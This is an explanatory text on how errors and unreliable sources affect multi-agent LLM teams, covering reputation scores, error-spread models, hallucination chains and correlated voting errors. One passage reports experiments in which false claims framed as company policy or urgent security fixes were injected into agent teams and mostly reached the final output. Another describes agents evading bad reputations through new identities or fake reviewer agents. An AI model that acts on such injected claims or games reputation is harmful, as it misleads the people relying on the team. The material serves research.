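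The conclusion depends heavily on the sources being independent. If B and C copy the same outdated catalogue, they will repeat the same errors, and the orchestrator may exclude the one source that checked the shelf.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment on whether models draw such conclusions without prompting. A Claude model made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it couldn't observe, such as which of two routes to take. Its only information came from four scripted "scouts", each of which reported on part of that world, such as the speed of one route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decision. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the lies eventually contradicted an honest report, but nobody told the model that a source might be unreliable.

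Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. "Trust everyone" averaged all the reports, even when they contradicted each other. "Learn who lies" excluded the liar's reports once two other scouts had contradicted it. Accuracy fell as the liar lied more often, but Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 0.85, while the weaker Sonnet models fell to 0.62. Newer models generally closed more of the gap between the two policies, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

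The results suggest that models are getting better at spotting a bad source, at least within the Claude family. The method should also work on honest errors, since a scout with a faulty sensor contradicts the others just as a liar does. However, the test was favourable in some respects, because only one of the four sources was bad, the scouts followed a script, and their reports overlapped by design. By contrast, a manufacturer that asks one supplier about the supplier's own warehouse has nothing to compare the answer with until the delivery arrives. More suspicion isn't always better, because a receiver can also reject valid corrections. In *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026), only the GPT-6 models were good at distinguishing valid corrections from manipulation under pressure from users.

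Some models disregard a source's track record even when they are shown it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models scenarios in which two sources contradicted each other, and told them how often each source had been right before. They then swapped only the two records and measured how much the models' choices shifted. If the reports are otherwise equally good, a receiver that follows Bayes' rule should always side with the source with the better record, so the swap should shift its choices by 100 points. Zhang, Jiang and Lu also measured how much the models' choices depended on whether reports came from independent evidence.

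| Model | Identified the better record | Shift when records were swapped | Effect of independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 0.7 points |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 26.9 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 18.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 0.4 |

All six models could identify which source had the better record, but this had no effect on Qwen3.8-27B's choices. GPT-6 Sol always followed the record and hardly responded to the sources' independence. The design may exaggerate that contrast, because the tests of independence also varied the sources' records, and a model that always follows the record can't respond to much else. Still, the models differed enough that the model chosen for an orchestrator can determine which of two contradictory sources it believes.

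Instructions can change this. In two Qwen models, adding a principle for weighing the evidence to a structured list of that evidence raised the effect of the record by 39 and 47 points, compared with the list alone. Giving an orchestrator a supplier's history may therefore achieve little unless its instructions explain how to use it.

Models show similar gaps when they judge the evidence itself. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), six models reliably detected fabricated statistics in isolation but accepted them when combining several sources, sometimes after flagging the fabrication in their own reasoning. *The SMeL Test* (2025) found that when sources conflicted, no tested model consistently preferred the reliable ones, though reasoning models did better. Those models are now old, and GPT-6 Sol's perfect response to track records suggests the newest ones can do much better.

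### Reputation scores

Researchers on multi-agent systems worked on track records long before language models existed. A standard approach treats a sender's unknown success rate as a *beta distribution*, a curve over all rates from 0 to 1. If every rate is equally likely at first, then after s successes and f failures the curve has parameters s + 1 and f + 1, and its mean is

(s + 1) / (s + f + 2).

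The stock agent's 184 successes in 200 reports give a score of 185/202 = 91.6%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. A new supplier with 9 successes in 10 gets 10/12 = 83.3%, with a standard deviation of about 10 points. Buying from the new supplier has a positive expected value, but there is a 32% chance that its true rate is below the break-even rate of 80%. An agent with no history scores 50%, so an orchestrator that follows the scores strictly will never buy from it or learn whether it is reliable. Small trial orders can provide the missing history.

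A score is an overall average, so it can be misleading when the task changes. The stock agent's score would be 69% for specialist parts alone. The orchestrator could keep a separate score for each type of part, but each score would be based on fewer records, so the orchestrator would need more orders before it could rely on that score.

A long record also makes it harder to notice a change in the agent. Suppose the supplier switches to the warehouse system that reduced the success rate to 77%, or to a worse model that has the same effect. The stock agent keeps its 200 old results, so its score falls below 80% only after about 780 more orders. At an average loss of £45 per order, the manufacturer loses about £35,000 before the score falls low enough to make it stop.

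The usual remedy is to give old results less weight. If the orchestrator multiplies both counts by 0.98 after each order, its record covers the equivalent of about 50 orders, and the score falls below 80% after about 63 orders. But the score also becomes noisier, so a few unlucky deliveries can make it drop. If the orchestrator then stops buying, it gets no new results and won't notice when the supplier fixes the problem. If suppliers announced every change of model or database, buyers could start a new record at the right time.

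Reputation scores are also less reliable when agents can easily create new identities. In Anthropic's words, agents "enter the market with no reputation to lose". Suppose buyers give unknown agents a starting score of 83% to give newcomers a chance. An agent whose score has dropped to 77% can do better by returning under a new name. Distrusting all newcomers would remove this incentive but shut out honest ones. If buyers share their ratings, a supplier can also create dozens of buyer agents to praise its own service. Signed Agent Cards help a little because buyers can attach the record to the company that holds the key instead of to the agent's name. But the company can use the same key to sign a card for an agent that runs on a completely different model.

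Ratings from genuine buyers can mislead too if the buyers influence one another. *6G Reasoning Agent Societies* (Chergui, Fernández-Martínez and colleagues, 2026) analyses a similar problem in agents that might run future mobile networks. In its example, one agent has no data on user traffic but reports a load of 70 out of 100. A second agent, whose own data suggest about 35, reads this and reports 52. Checking each agent's report against the data available to that agent catches the unsupported 70 but misses the 52, because the second agent does have relevant data.

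They prove that such separate checks always miss the part of the deviation that comes from agents influencing one another or sharing data:

total deviation = sum of the separate deviations + Φ.

Deviation measures how far the agents' messages depart from what one would expect given their own data. Φ, the *total correlation*, measures how much the messages depend on one another. It is zero if they are independent and positive otherwise, so adding up separate checks can make a group look more trustworthy than it is, but never less. In tests, Φ was up to 23% of the total.

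The same applies when an orchestrator adds up other buyers' ratings. If ten buyers report a success with a supplier, the beta formula gives a score of 11/12 = 91.7%. If eight of them are describing the same delivery, there are only three separate successes, and the score falls to 4/5 = 80%, the rate at which buying breaks even.

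## How one agent's error spreads to others

Suppose the order reader misreads the factory's request for 400 bearings as 40. The orchestrator asks the stock agent about 40, the stock agent replies that they are in stock, and the approving agent approves the small order. The messages all agree, and every agent after the order reader has done its job correctly, but the factory will be 360 bearings short. The harm from such an error depends on how readily other agents adopt it and on whether any of them corrects it.

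### Multiplying success rates

A common first estimate of a team's reliability is the product of its members' success rates. If ten agents work in a chain and each gets its step right 95% of the time, the estimate is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%. For five such agents it is 77%, below the 80% at which buying bearings breaks even. This *product rule* assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that no agent corrects an earlier error, and that the result is right only if every step is.

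In practice, errors often cluster in the same difficult jobs. Suppose nine jobs in ten are easy enough that no agent fails, while in the tenth each agent has a 50% chance of getting its step right. Each agent is still right 95% of the time overall, but the chain now completes about 90% of its jobs without an error. Clustering raises the chain's success rate because several errors in the same job spoil only that job.

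Correction can make an equally large difference. Suppose each agent spoils correct work 5% of the time and repairs wrong work with probability r. If the work is right with probability p before a step, the probability afterwards is

0.95p + r(1 − p).

With r = 0, this gives the product rule's 60% after ten steps. With r = 20%, the rate is 81% after ten steps and never falls below 80%, however long the chain is. Real teams make such repairs, as in the successful debates Pitre and colleagues studied.

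Some steps are also unnecessary. Kim and colleagues describe a Minecraft task in which an orchestrator assigned one agent to research a recipe, a second to check the inventory and a third to craft the item. Only the crafting was necessary, because looking up the recipe took no time and every agent could see the inventory. Errors by the first two agents do no harm if the third ignores their output, but if it relies on them, the extra steps add two ways for the task to fail.

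The rule can also overestimate reliability if the 95% comes from testing each agent alone with perfect instructions. If one brief in sixteen goes wrong, as Rong He estimated, nine handoffs would lower the 60% to about 34%.

### A model of adoption

The product rule gives one success rate for a whole chain, but it doesn't show which agents have adopted a wrong claim or how the connections between agents affect its spread. Xie and colleagues use the kind of model epidemiologists apply to infections to follow a single false claim, such as "the factory wants 40 bearings", through a team round by round.

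Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i has adopted the claim at round t. The *coverage* S(t) is the average of these probabilities over all agents, which is the expected share of the team that has adopted the claim. The model has two parameters. The first, β, is the probability that one message from an adopter causes its receiver to adopt the claim. The second, δ, is the probability that an adopter drops the claim in a given round, whether because it notices the mistake, checks a source or forgets.

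If agent j has adopted the claim with probability sⱼ, its message causes agent i to adopt it with probability βsⱼ and fails to do so with probability 1 − βsⱼ. The model assumes that different senders' messages succeed or fail independently. All of them then fail with a probability equal to the product of the separate failure probabilities, so at least one succeeds with probability

fᵢ = 1 − Π (1 − βsⱼ),

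where the product runs over all the agents whose messages agent i receives. An agent holds the claim in the next round if it already held it and didn't drop it, or if it didn't hold it and now adopts it:

sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) fᵢ(t).

When one agent in a mesh of five starts with the error, coverage is 0.20. With β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, the values that best fitted data from such a mesh, that agent keeps the claim in the first round with probability 0.975, and each of the other four adopts it with probability 0.37. Coverage rises to (0.975 + 4 × 0.37)/5 ≈ 0.49.

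In the second round, the four can also pick up the claim from one another. For one that hasn't yet adopted it, the probability of doing so now is

1 − (1 − 0.37 × 0.975) × (1 − 0.37 × 0.37)³ ≈ 0.59.

Its overall probability of holding the claim becomes 0.975 × 0.37 + 0.63 × 0.59 ≈ 0.73, and coverage reaches 0.78.

| Round | Agent that made the error | Each other agent | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
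| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.92 |

Coverage eventually levels off at about 0.97. The first agent's probability of holding the claim rises slightly in the third round because an agent that drops the claim can adopt it again from the others. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that stays above a chosen threshold for a set number of rounds. With a threshold of 75% and a minimum of two rounds, this team would reach false consensus by the third round.

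### When a claim keeps spreading

The same equation gives a condition for early growth. While few agents have adopted the claim, all the probabilities are small. The chance that at least one message succeeds is then roughly the sum of the separate chances, and 1 − sᵢ is close to 1. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever the row's agent receives messages from the column's agent, and a 0 everywhere else. The update becomes

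s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t),

where s is the list of all the agents' probabilities and I is the identity matrix, which leaves that list unchanged. Over repeated rounds, the list grows or shrinks by a factor that approaches (1 − δ) + βρ(A). The *spectral radius* ρ(A) is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of A, and it serves as an effective number of senders per agent. The claim spreads at first if the factor exceeds 1, which means that

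βρ(A) > δ.

In the five-agent mesh, every agent receives messages from the other four, so ρ(A) = 4. The factor is 0.975 + 0.37 × 4 = 2.455, which matches the rise in the expected number of adopters from 1 to 2.455 in the first round of the example. In a five-agent star with messages in both directions, ρ(A) = 2.

Since βρ(A) is 1.48 in the mesh and δ can't exceed 1, no amount of later correction by the adopters could prevent early growth. The agents would have to adopt fewer false claims to begin with, which is the aim of Xie and colleagues' claim-screening layer. To prevent early growth at δ = 0.025, β would have to fall below 0.00625. Almost any mesh whose agents give weight to each other's messages therefore meets the condition for early growth, so the condition is a poor way to tell safer meshes from riskier ones.

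The condition is no help for a one-way chain. No agent's output comes back to it, so a claim can't reinforce itself, and the spectral radius is zero whatever the value of β. Errors still travel down the chain. With β = 0.92, the value fitted for chains, an error by the first of five agents reaches the last in 0.92⁴ ≈ 72% of single passes. The claim would eventually die out if the agents sometimes dropped it, but at the fitted δ of 0.005 the first agent would need about 138 rounds to have an even chance of dropping it, and the job would be finished long before then.

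### How far to trust the model

The fitted values come from an experiment in which Xie and colleagues gave one of five agents a random, meaningless codeword and counted another agent as an adopter if its output contained the codeword. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. An agent has no reason to reject a meaningless codeword, so the low values of δ are weak evidence of how often agents correct a false claim.

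The fitted curves were typically within 3 to 7 percentage points of the observed coverage, but each fit adjusted two parameters to match only four data points, which made a close match easier to achieve. When Xie and colleagues fitted the model to logs of runs with actual false claims, the typical error was about 17 percentage points.

β also varied with the topology, from 0.37 in the mesh to 0.67 in the star and 0.92 in the chain. One plausible reason is that an agent with four incoming messages pays less attention to each than an agent with only one. Whatever the reason, a value measured in one arrangement can't be used to predict the spread in another. The independence assumption is doubtful too, since an agent may give a claim extra weight because it is popular. Xie and colleagues themselves describe the growth condition as a heuristic and warn against using it as a calibrated predictor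 of risk. The model is still useful for showing why repeated exchange can turn one error into a team-wide one, even when each message has only a modest chance of persuading its receiver.

### Planted errors in six frameworks

Xie and colleagues then planted a believable error, an outdated notice that a data source had moved, in six frameworks with three or four agents each. By the end, every agent in five of the frameworks had adopted the error, as had an average of 89% of agents in the sixth, LangChain.

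The error's spread depended on how the agents were connected. In chains, it moved from one agent to the next. In LangGraph, which connected the agents in a star, the share of agents it had reached jumped as soon as the supervising agent adopted the erroneous notice. In meshes, it reached every agent within three messages.

Some of these teams included a reviewer or a quality-assurance agent, and the error spread anyway. In LangChain and MetaGPT, for example, the reviewer read documents from earlier agents. If those documents all rely on the same notice, they look consistent, and a reviewer without an outside source has little reason to object. The approving agent likewise has little reason to object when it sees an order for 40 bearings, an enquiry about 40 and a confirmation of 40.

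However, the design made the first agent likely to accept the notice, because it was part of that agent's system-level instructions. Developers use such instructions to tell an agent how to behave, and models are trained to follow them. Something similar could happen if a supplier moved to a new warehouse database but forgot to update the stock agent's instructions. Most honest errors, such as misread orders and stale counts, don't come from system-level instructions.

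A second experiment suggests that false claims spread much more often when they appear authoritative. Xie and colleagues inserted false claims as ordinary messages and checked whether they affected the team's final output. Plainly worded claims almost never did, except on logic and calculation problems in MetaGPT, where they got through in 47% of runs. When the researchers presented a claim as company policy or an urgent security fix, it reached the final output in 77% to 100% of runs in every framework except CrewAI, where the rate was 32% to 52%.

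These were deliberate attacks, but they show that wording can influence a receiving agent more than evidence does. An honest error could spread in the same way if it sounds official. The two experiments' rates aren't directly comparable, because the first counted agents and the second counted final outputs. It would also be a mistake to treat the 100% adoption in the first as typical of everyday errors.

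### Errors at the hub and at a leaf

In a star network, an error's reach depends heavily on where it starts. When Xie and colleagues planted an error in the central agent, or hub, all the agents adopted it in both frameworks they tested. When they planted it in an outer agent, or leaf, whose errors have to pass through the hub to reach the others, the adoption rate was 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph.

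The leaf figures are hard to interpret. In a team of four, if the leaf adopted the error planted in it, at least 25% of the agents would hold that error. The averages were only 10% to 16%, so either the leaf often didn't adopt the error or the researchers left it out of the count. If the leaf often ignored the error, part of the difference was not due to filtering by the hub.

The adoption model doesn't predict such strong containment either. With the values fitted for a five-agent star (β = 0.67, δ = 0), an error that starts at the hub reaches 91% coverage after two rounds, and one that starts at a leaf reaches 65%. The model assumes that the hub accepts claims as readily as any other agent. A real supervisor may compare a worker's output with the task and with other workers' outputs, and be much more selective.

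A hub can stop a leaf agent's error only if it has evidence to check the leaf's output against. In the purchasing team, an orchestrator that has the factory's original request can notice that the order reader wrote 40 instead of 400. It can't see the supplier's warehouse, so it can't check a stock count the same way and would pass on a wrong one.

An error at the hub reaches more agents, but the best model is sometimes more useful as a worker. Kim and colleagues combined strong and weak models in teams that researched questions on the web. In all three model families they tested, a weak orchestrator with strong workers did better than a strong orchestrator with weak workers, probably because workers do most of the research and strong ones leave fewer errors for the orchestrator to catch.

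### Late corrections

The longer a wrong claim goes unnoticed, the more work depends on it. Suppose an agent misreads an order quantity of 400 as 40. If someone catches the error before the orchestrator contacts the supplier, only one number has to change. A day later, the purchase order, the delivery booking and the factory's production plan may all contain 40. A message with the correct quantity then looks like the mistake, because it contradicts the rest of the record.

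Xie and colleagues call this growing resistance *consensus inertia*. In a workflow with software roles such as architect and quality-assurance engineer, they intervened at different steps and counted how many rounds of output the error had already affected. The average rose from 1.0 round at step 2 to 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

This count measures how much wrong material has built up before a correction, but not whether the correction works. It also rises almost automatically the longer the researchers wait to send one. A stronger test would be to send the same correction at different steps and compare how often the final result is right. Late corrections plausibly fail more often, especially if they go to only one agent and others have already stored the wrong figure. To replace the 40 everywhere, the orchestrator would need to know which messages and files had used it.

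### The 17-fold figure

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, while a central orchestrator limits the amplification to 4.4. The first figure is widely quoted and appears to show that agent teams make errors far more common. The study covers 260 configurations, combining five architectures with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks. It is one of the more careful comparisons of agent teams because all the architectures had the same tools, prompts and total computing budget.

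The 17.2 figure is a *trace-level* estimate, based on the tokens in the agents' logs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. It can't be a multiple of the share of tasks that fail, because a single agent failed 53.4% of the tasks on average, and 17.2 times that would be over 900%.

Kim and colleagues also define a *task-level* measure, the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's, and put it at about 1.1 to 1.3. The study's average success rates give smaller ratios for most architectures (third column below).

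| Architecture | Tasks solved | Failure rate relative to one agent | Trace-level amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents | 37.0% | 1.18 | 17.2 |
| Mesh | 47.7% | 0.98 | 7.8 |
| Star | 46.3% | 1.01 | 4.4 |
| Star with links between workers | 45.2% | 1.03 | 5.1 |

The highest figure also comes from the only team design in which agents never read each other's messages. An error therefore can't spread from one agent to another, though it can reach the final answer because the aggregator joins the agents' outputs without comparing them. It's unclear what the extra work consists of, because the same study recorded no coordination failures in this design.

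Kim and colleagues tested whether the trace-level measure helped predict performance after controlling for other features of the team, the model and the task. It had no significant effect by itself (p = 0.66). It had a significant negative effect in combination with a high single-agent success rate (p = 0.022), but this effect was no longer significant after correction for the 19 predictors tested.

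That result doesn't show that the spread of errors is harmless. Each architecture has a single trace-level value of error amplification for all six benchmarks, so the analysis had only five values. It could hardly separate the effect of error amplification from other differences between the architectures, such as how many messages they use.

In the study, whether a team outperformed a single agent depended on the task. On financial analysis, a team with an orchestrator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because one worker could study news while others examined company filings and operations. On Minecraft planning, where each move depends on earlier ones, every team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

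Exchanging messages reduced some errors and increased others. Teams in which the agents or an orchestrator checked the agents' work made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents. But they solved only about as many tasks, probably because messages used up part of a fixed budget. Accumulated numerical errors, such as rounding errors, occurred at a rate of 21% to 24% for single agents and 18% for star and mesh teams. The rate was 26% for star teams with extra links between workers, where the agents passed rounding errors on to each other.

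### Chains in which errors shrink

Two studies from 2026 track *hallucinations*, claims that a model makes without factual support, as agents read and revise each other's answers. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split every answer into separate claims and scored each claim from 0, if established facts fully supported it, to 1, if they did not support it at all.

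In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. To see why, the researchers matched claims in each answer with those in the next.

| What happened to a claim at the next agent | Share |
|---|---|
| The agent corrected it | 35.2% |
| It stayed wrong | 21.3% |
| It became less wrong | 19.4% |
| The agent deleted it | 11.4% |
| It became more wrong | 7.3% |
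| The agent spoiled or needlessly removed a right claim | 3.8% |
| Its meaning changed in some other way | 1.6% |

Corrections were far more common than errors that got worse, which contradicts the product rule's assumption that no agent repairs earlier mistakes. But some of the improvement came from deletion, and agents also damaged correct claims. Factual accuracy fell slightly along the chain, from 0.789 to 0.769. A single model that could consult documents had a worse support score (0.352) but better accuracy (0.815). A buyer who needs a complete and accurate answer might therefore prefer one agent with a good source to three agents that edit each other's work.

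The order of the models also explains part of the improvement. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, so GPT-5.3 evidently always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could have fallen simply because the models later in the chain make fewer unsupported claims.

Jamshidi and colleagues also varied the order in which the models answered, and the results suggest that some of the improvement was real. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.33 when it answered last and 0.42 when it answered first. That drop of about 0.09 is a better estimate of the benefit of reading earlier answers than the drop of 0.15 in the main experiment.

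The agents could still see the original question, an advantage that agents in a telephone game lack. They were also different models with somewhat different knowledge. An agent that receives only "the factory wants 40 bearings" can't recover the missing 360, however capable it is.

In the other study, *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026), six agents running on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max answered 1,317 factual questions and exchanged their answers over five rounds. Without planted errors, the share of hallucinated claims didn't grow between the first and last rounds. The last round's share was 0.94 times the first's according to one table and 1.00 times according to another. When one agent inserted false claims in the first round, the share grew by a factor of 1.28.

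Planted errors probably spread more than ordinary mistakes because the agent that introduced them had been set up to promote them. An agent that makes an ordinary mistake may abandon it after reading five better answers. But even planted errors spread much less than the near-total adoption in the six frameworks would suggest.

Jamshidi also compared three networks under attack. In a ring, each agent communicates only with its neighbours. In a hub-heavy network, a few agents have many more links than the rest.

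| Network | Growth in hallucinations over five rounds | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|
| Ring | 1.18 | 0.86 |
| Full mesh | 1.37 | 1.13 |
| Hub-heavy | 1.45 | 1.21 |

The *reproduction number* is the estimated number of further adoptions each hallucinated claim causes. A claim should die out when this number is below 1, yet hallucinations grew by 18% in the ring. One possible reason is that the number measures only the spread of existing claims, while agents also keep making new errors.

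The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain. Jamshidi biased the program that verified claims so that it accepted false ones. The resulting growth is 1.45-fold in one table, but the round-by-round shares rise from 8.9% to 16.4%, a 1.84-fold increase. The ranking of the networks is more credible because it agrees with the experiments on stars, in which errors at the hub reached far more agents than errors at a leaf. A ring limits the damage because a wrong claim has fewer routes to spread, but corrections also have to travel along those few links.

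## Votes among agents whose errors are correlated

Agents can make the same mistake without exchanging messages. Suppose the orchestrator asks five agents whether a supplier can deliver 400 bearings by Friday. No agent sees another's answer, and a program counts the votes. If the agents make unrelated mistakes, the majority will be right more often than any one of them. If all five query the same outdated database, they will probably all give the same wrong answer. Their errors are then *correlated*, meaning the agents err together more often than they would by chance.

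### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than its members. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the assumptions behind his theorem:

- There are two options, and exactly one is correct.
- An odd number of voters each choose one option, and the option with more votes wins.
- Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly.
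- That probability is above 50%.
- The voters are independent, so learning that one is wrong doesn't change the probability that another is wrong.

Under these assumptions, a larger group is always more reliable, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. If five agents are each right 80% of the time, the probability that at least three of them are right is

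10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94.2%.

The 10 and the 5 count the possible sets of three and four correct agents.

A narrow majority deserves less confidence than a wide one. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), a majority that wins by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵈ).

With five agents that are each right 80% of the time, a 4–1 majority is right 98.5% of the time and a unanimous one 99.9%. A 3–2 majority is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent. If, before the vote, the supplier had a 50% chance of being able to deliver, buying on a 3–2 vote would only break even.

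When agents err independently and each is right less than 50% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. Five such agents that are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 31.7% of the time. Even capable agents can fall below 50% on a particular kind of question, such as when special-order parts will arrive, if they tend to assume the standard delivery time.

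The 50% threshold applies only to a choice between two options. When a large group of agents has to name a bearing's size, the right size will still get the most votes if 40% of the agents are right and the other votes scatter over many wrong sizes.

*Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) cites proofs that as a group of independent voters grows, its majority becomes almost certain to be correct, even if the voters' accuracies differ, as long as their average accuracy stays above 50%. But in a small group, weak agents can outvote a strong one. One agent with 90% accuracy and four with 60% produce a correct majority only 78.6% of the time, so the orchestrator would do better to ask the strong agent alone.

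When agents report a number, such as a stock count, the median can replace the majority vote. An agent that reports 50,000 bearings instead of 500 can badly distort the average but hardly affects the median. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, describe an experiment, published in 1907, in which about 800 people at a fair guessed the weight of an ox. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198.

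Votes on linked questions can contradict one another even when each agent's beliefs are consistent. Suppose a supplier needs both bearings and a free lorry to make a delivery. One agent believes it has both, another believes it has only the bearings, and a third believes it has only the lorry. Most of the agents believe it has the bearings and most believe it has a lorry, but most also believe it can't deliver. An orchestrator should therefore decide in advance whether the agents will vote on the conclusion or on its parts.

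### A cause that all the agents share

Independence is probably the assumption that fails most often in practice. Suppose the five agents all rely on one tool. With probability 10%, the tool misleads them and they all answer wrongly. Otherwise, each is independently right 88.9% of the time. Each agent is still right 80% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.889 = 0.8). The majority is right 98.8% of the time when the tool works, and 89.0% of the time overall (0.9 × 0.988).

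| Agents | Independent, each right 80% | Shared tool, each right 80% | Independent, each right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% | 35.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% | 31.7% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 90.0% | 24.7% |
| 101 | over 99.9% | 90.0% | about 2% |

If agents share a tool that fails 10% of the time, and they are all wrong whenever it fails, then adding more agents cannot raise the accuracy of their majority vote above 90%. Testing the agents one at a time wouldn't reveal this problem if each is right 80% of the time whether or not they share a tool.

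The shared tool also makes a unanimous vote much weaker evidence. In this example, a unanimous vote is right only 83.3% of the time, while a 4–1 vote is right 99.8% of the time, because one dissenter rules out the fault that misleads everyone. If yes and no were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the manufacturer would gain an average of £50 by buying on a unanimous yes and £297 by buying on a 4–1 yes. The 4–1 vote's advantage depends on a fault that misleads every agent, and real faults are rarely that uniform.

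Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, explain why voters' errors are often correlated. Votes are independent only if the last thing that influences all of them is the fact in question, such as whether the bearings are on the shelf. Often it is instead a shared body of evidence, such as a database, which may misrepresent that fact.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016) argue in *Jury Theorems* that the assumptions of independence and competence are in basic tension, as the example of the shared tool illustrates. Across all questions, the agents are competent but not independent. If we consider only the questions on which the tool fails, their errors no longer depend on one another, but the agents are never right.

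A shared cause of error doesn't always limit how accurate a majority can become. Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that as a group grows, its chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that shared circumstances push the agents' accuracy below 50%. If the faulty tool lowers each agent's accuracy only to 60%, and each is right 82.2% of the time otherwise, the average is still 80%, but five agents produce a correct majority 93.0% of the time and 101 agents 99.8%.

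### How correlated models' errors are

A common way to express correlation is the *effective number of votes*,

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of voters and ρ is the average correlation between two voters' errors. It equals n if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. In the shared-tool example ρ is 0.44, so five agents are worth 1.8 votes, and no number of agents is worth more than 1/0.44 = 2.25.

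The effective number describes how much the share of correct votes fluctuates. It can't predict exactly how often the majority is right, because that also depends on how often three or more voters are right together (*Unanimously Bullish*, 2026). The five agents with the shared tool do almost as well as three independent ones, even though the formula gives them an effective number below two.

Agents that run on the same model are especially likely to act alike. In one experiment by Anthropic, 30 such agents started building a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave the same name, "mvp-game-loop", to their *branch*, a separate line of work on the shared code. Agents that make the same arbitrary choice may well make the same mistake when they face the same problem, though this experiment didn't measure errors. In another experiment, over half of the agents asked to build something impressive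 chose one of the same two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and don't all run on Claude.

Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how much combining repeated answers from one model improves accuracy. They asked 15 open-weight models for rough estimates of quantities that nobody could look up. Combining 30 answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been equally far off but unbiased on each question, the error would have fallen by at least 74%. Raising the temperature made the answers vary about four times as much, but changed the error of the combined answers by at most about 1%.

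Fortuna and Bertalanič found no correlation between the errors that remained after they accounted for each model's average error on a question. The 30 answers were therefore independent draws around the same wrong value. Averaging the answers does not remove this bias, which made up about 91% of the variance in a typical model's errors. The models had at most 72 billion parameters and answered with their thinking modes turned off, so the figures may not apply to the strongest current models.

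Different models also tend to choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm (random choices would match a third of the time) and 42% of the time on Hugging Face's leaderboard (13% for random choices). Wrong votes are therefore less spread out than they would be by chance, so the right answer is less likely to win when only a minority of agents choose it.

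Models from the same company made more similar errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. The regression that Kim, Garg and colleagues report implies that two Helm models from different companies, each one standard deviation above the average accuracy, would share a wrong answer about 74% of the time. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since good models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong.

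Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how much correlated errors harm a vote. Nine models from seven developers read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Answers were scored against the majority view of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority was right on 72% of the pairs, while simulated independent voters with the same error rates reached about 94%.

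The nine models agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 29 of them, or 9.1%. Independent voters would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Unanimous answers were still more reliable than divided ones, where the majority was right only 63% of the time, so the reversal in the shared-tool example didn't occur. On three other sets of questions, the models were equivalent to 2.0 to 2.5 independent voters, and the accuracy of their majority vote was 7 to 14 points below the prediction for independent voters.

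*Unanimously Bullish* examines stock-market predictions by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek. The models' errors had a correlation of 0.96, which made their three votes equivalent to 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters. A single voter with the same average accuracy would have done about as well as the three models.

Most of the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. The strongest current models make fewer mistakes on such questions, so a vote has fewer to correct, but they can still get the same question wrong, as most of the models did with one question in the exam by Kelly and colleagues.

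### Hard questions or shared flaws

Some of the apparent correlation may arise only because some questions are harder than others. Suppose every agent is right 99% of the time on the easy half of the questions and 61% of the time on the hard half, and the agents err independently on any given question. Overall, each agent is right 80% of the time, but any two agents' errors have a correlation of 0.23 because most of their errors fall on the hard questions.

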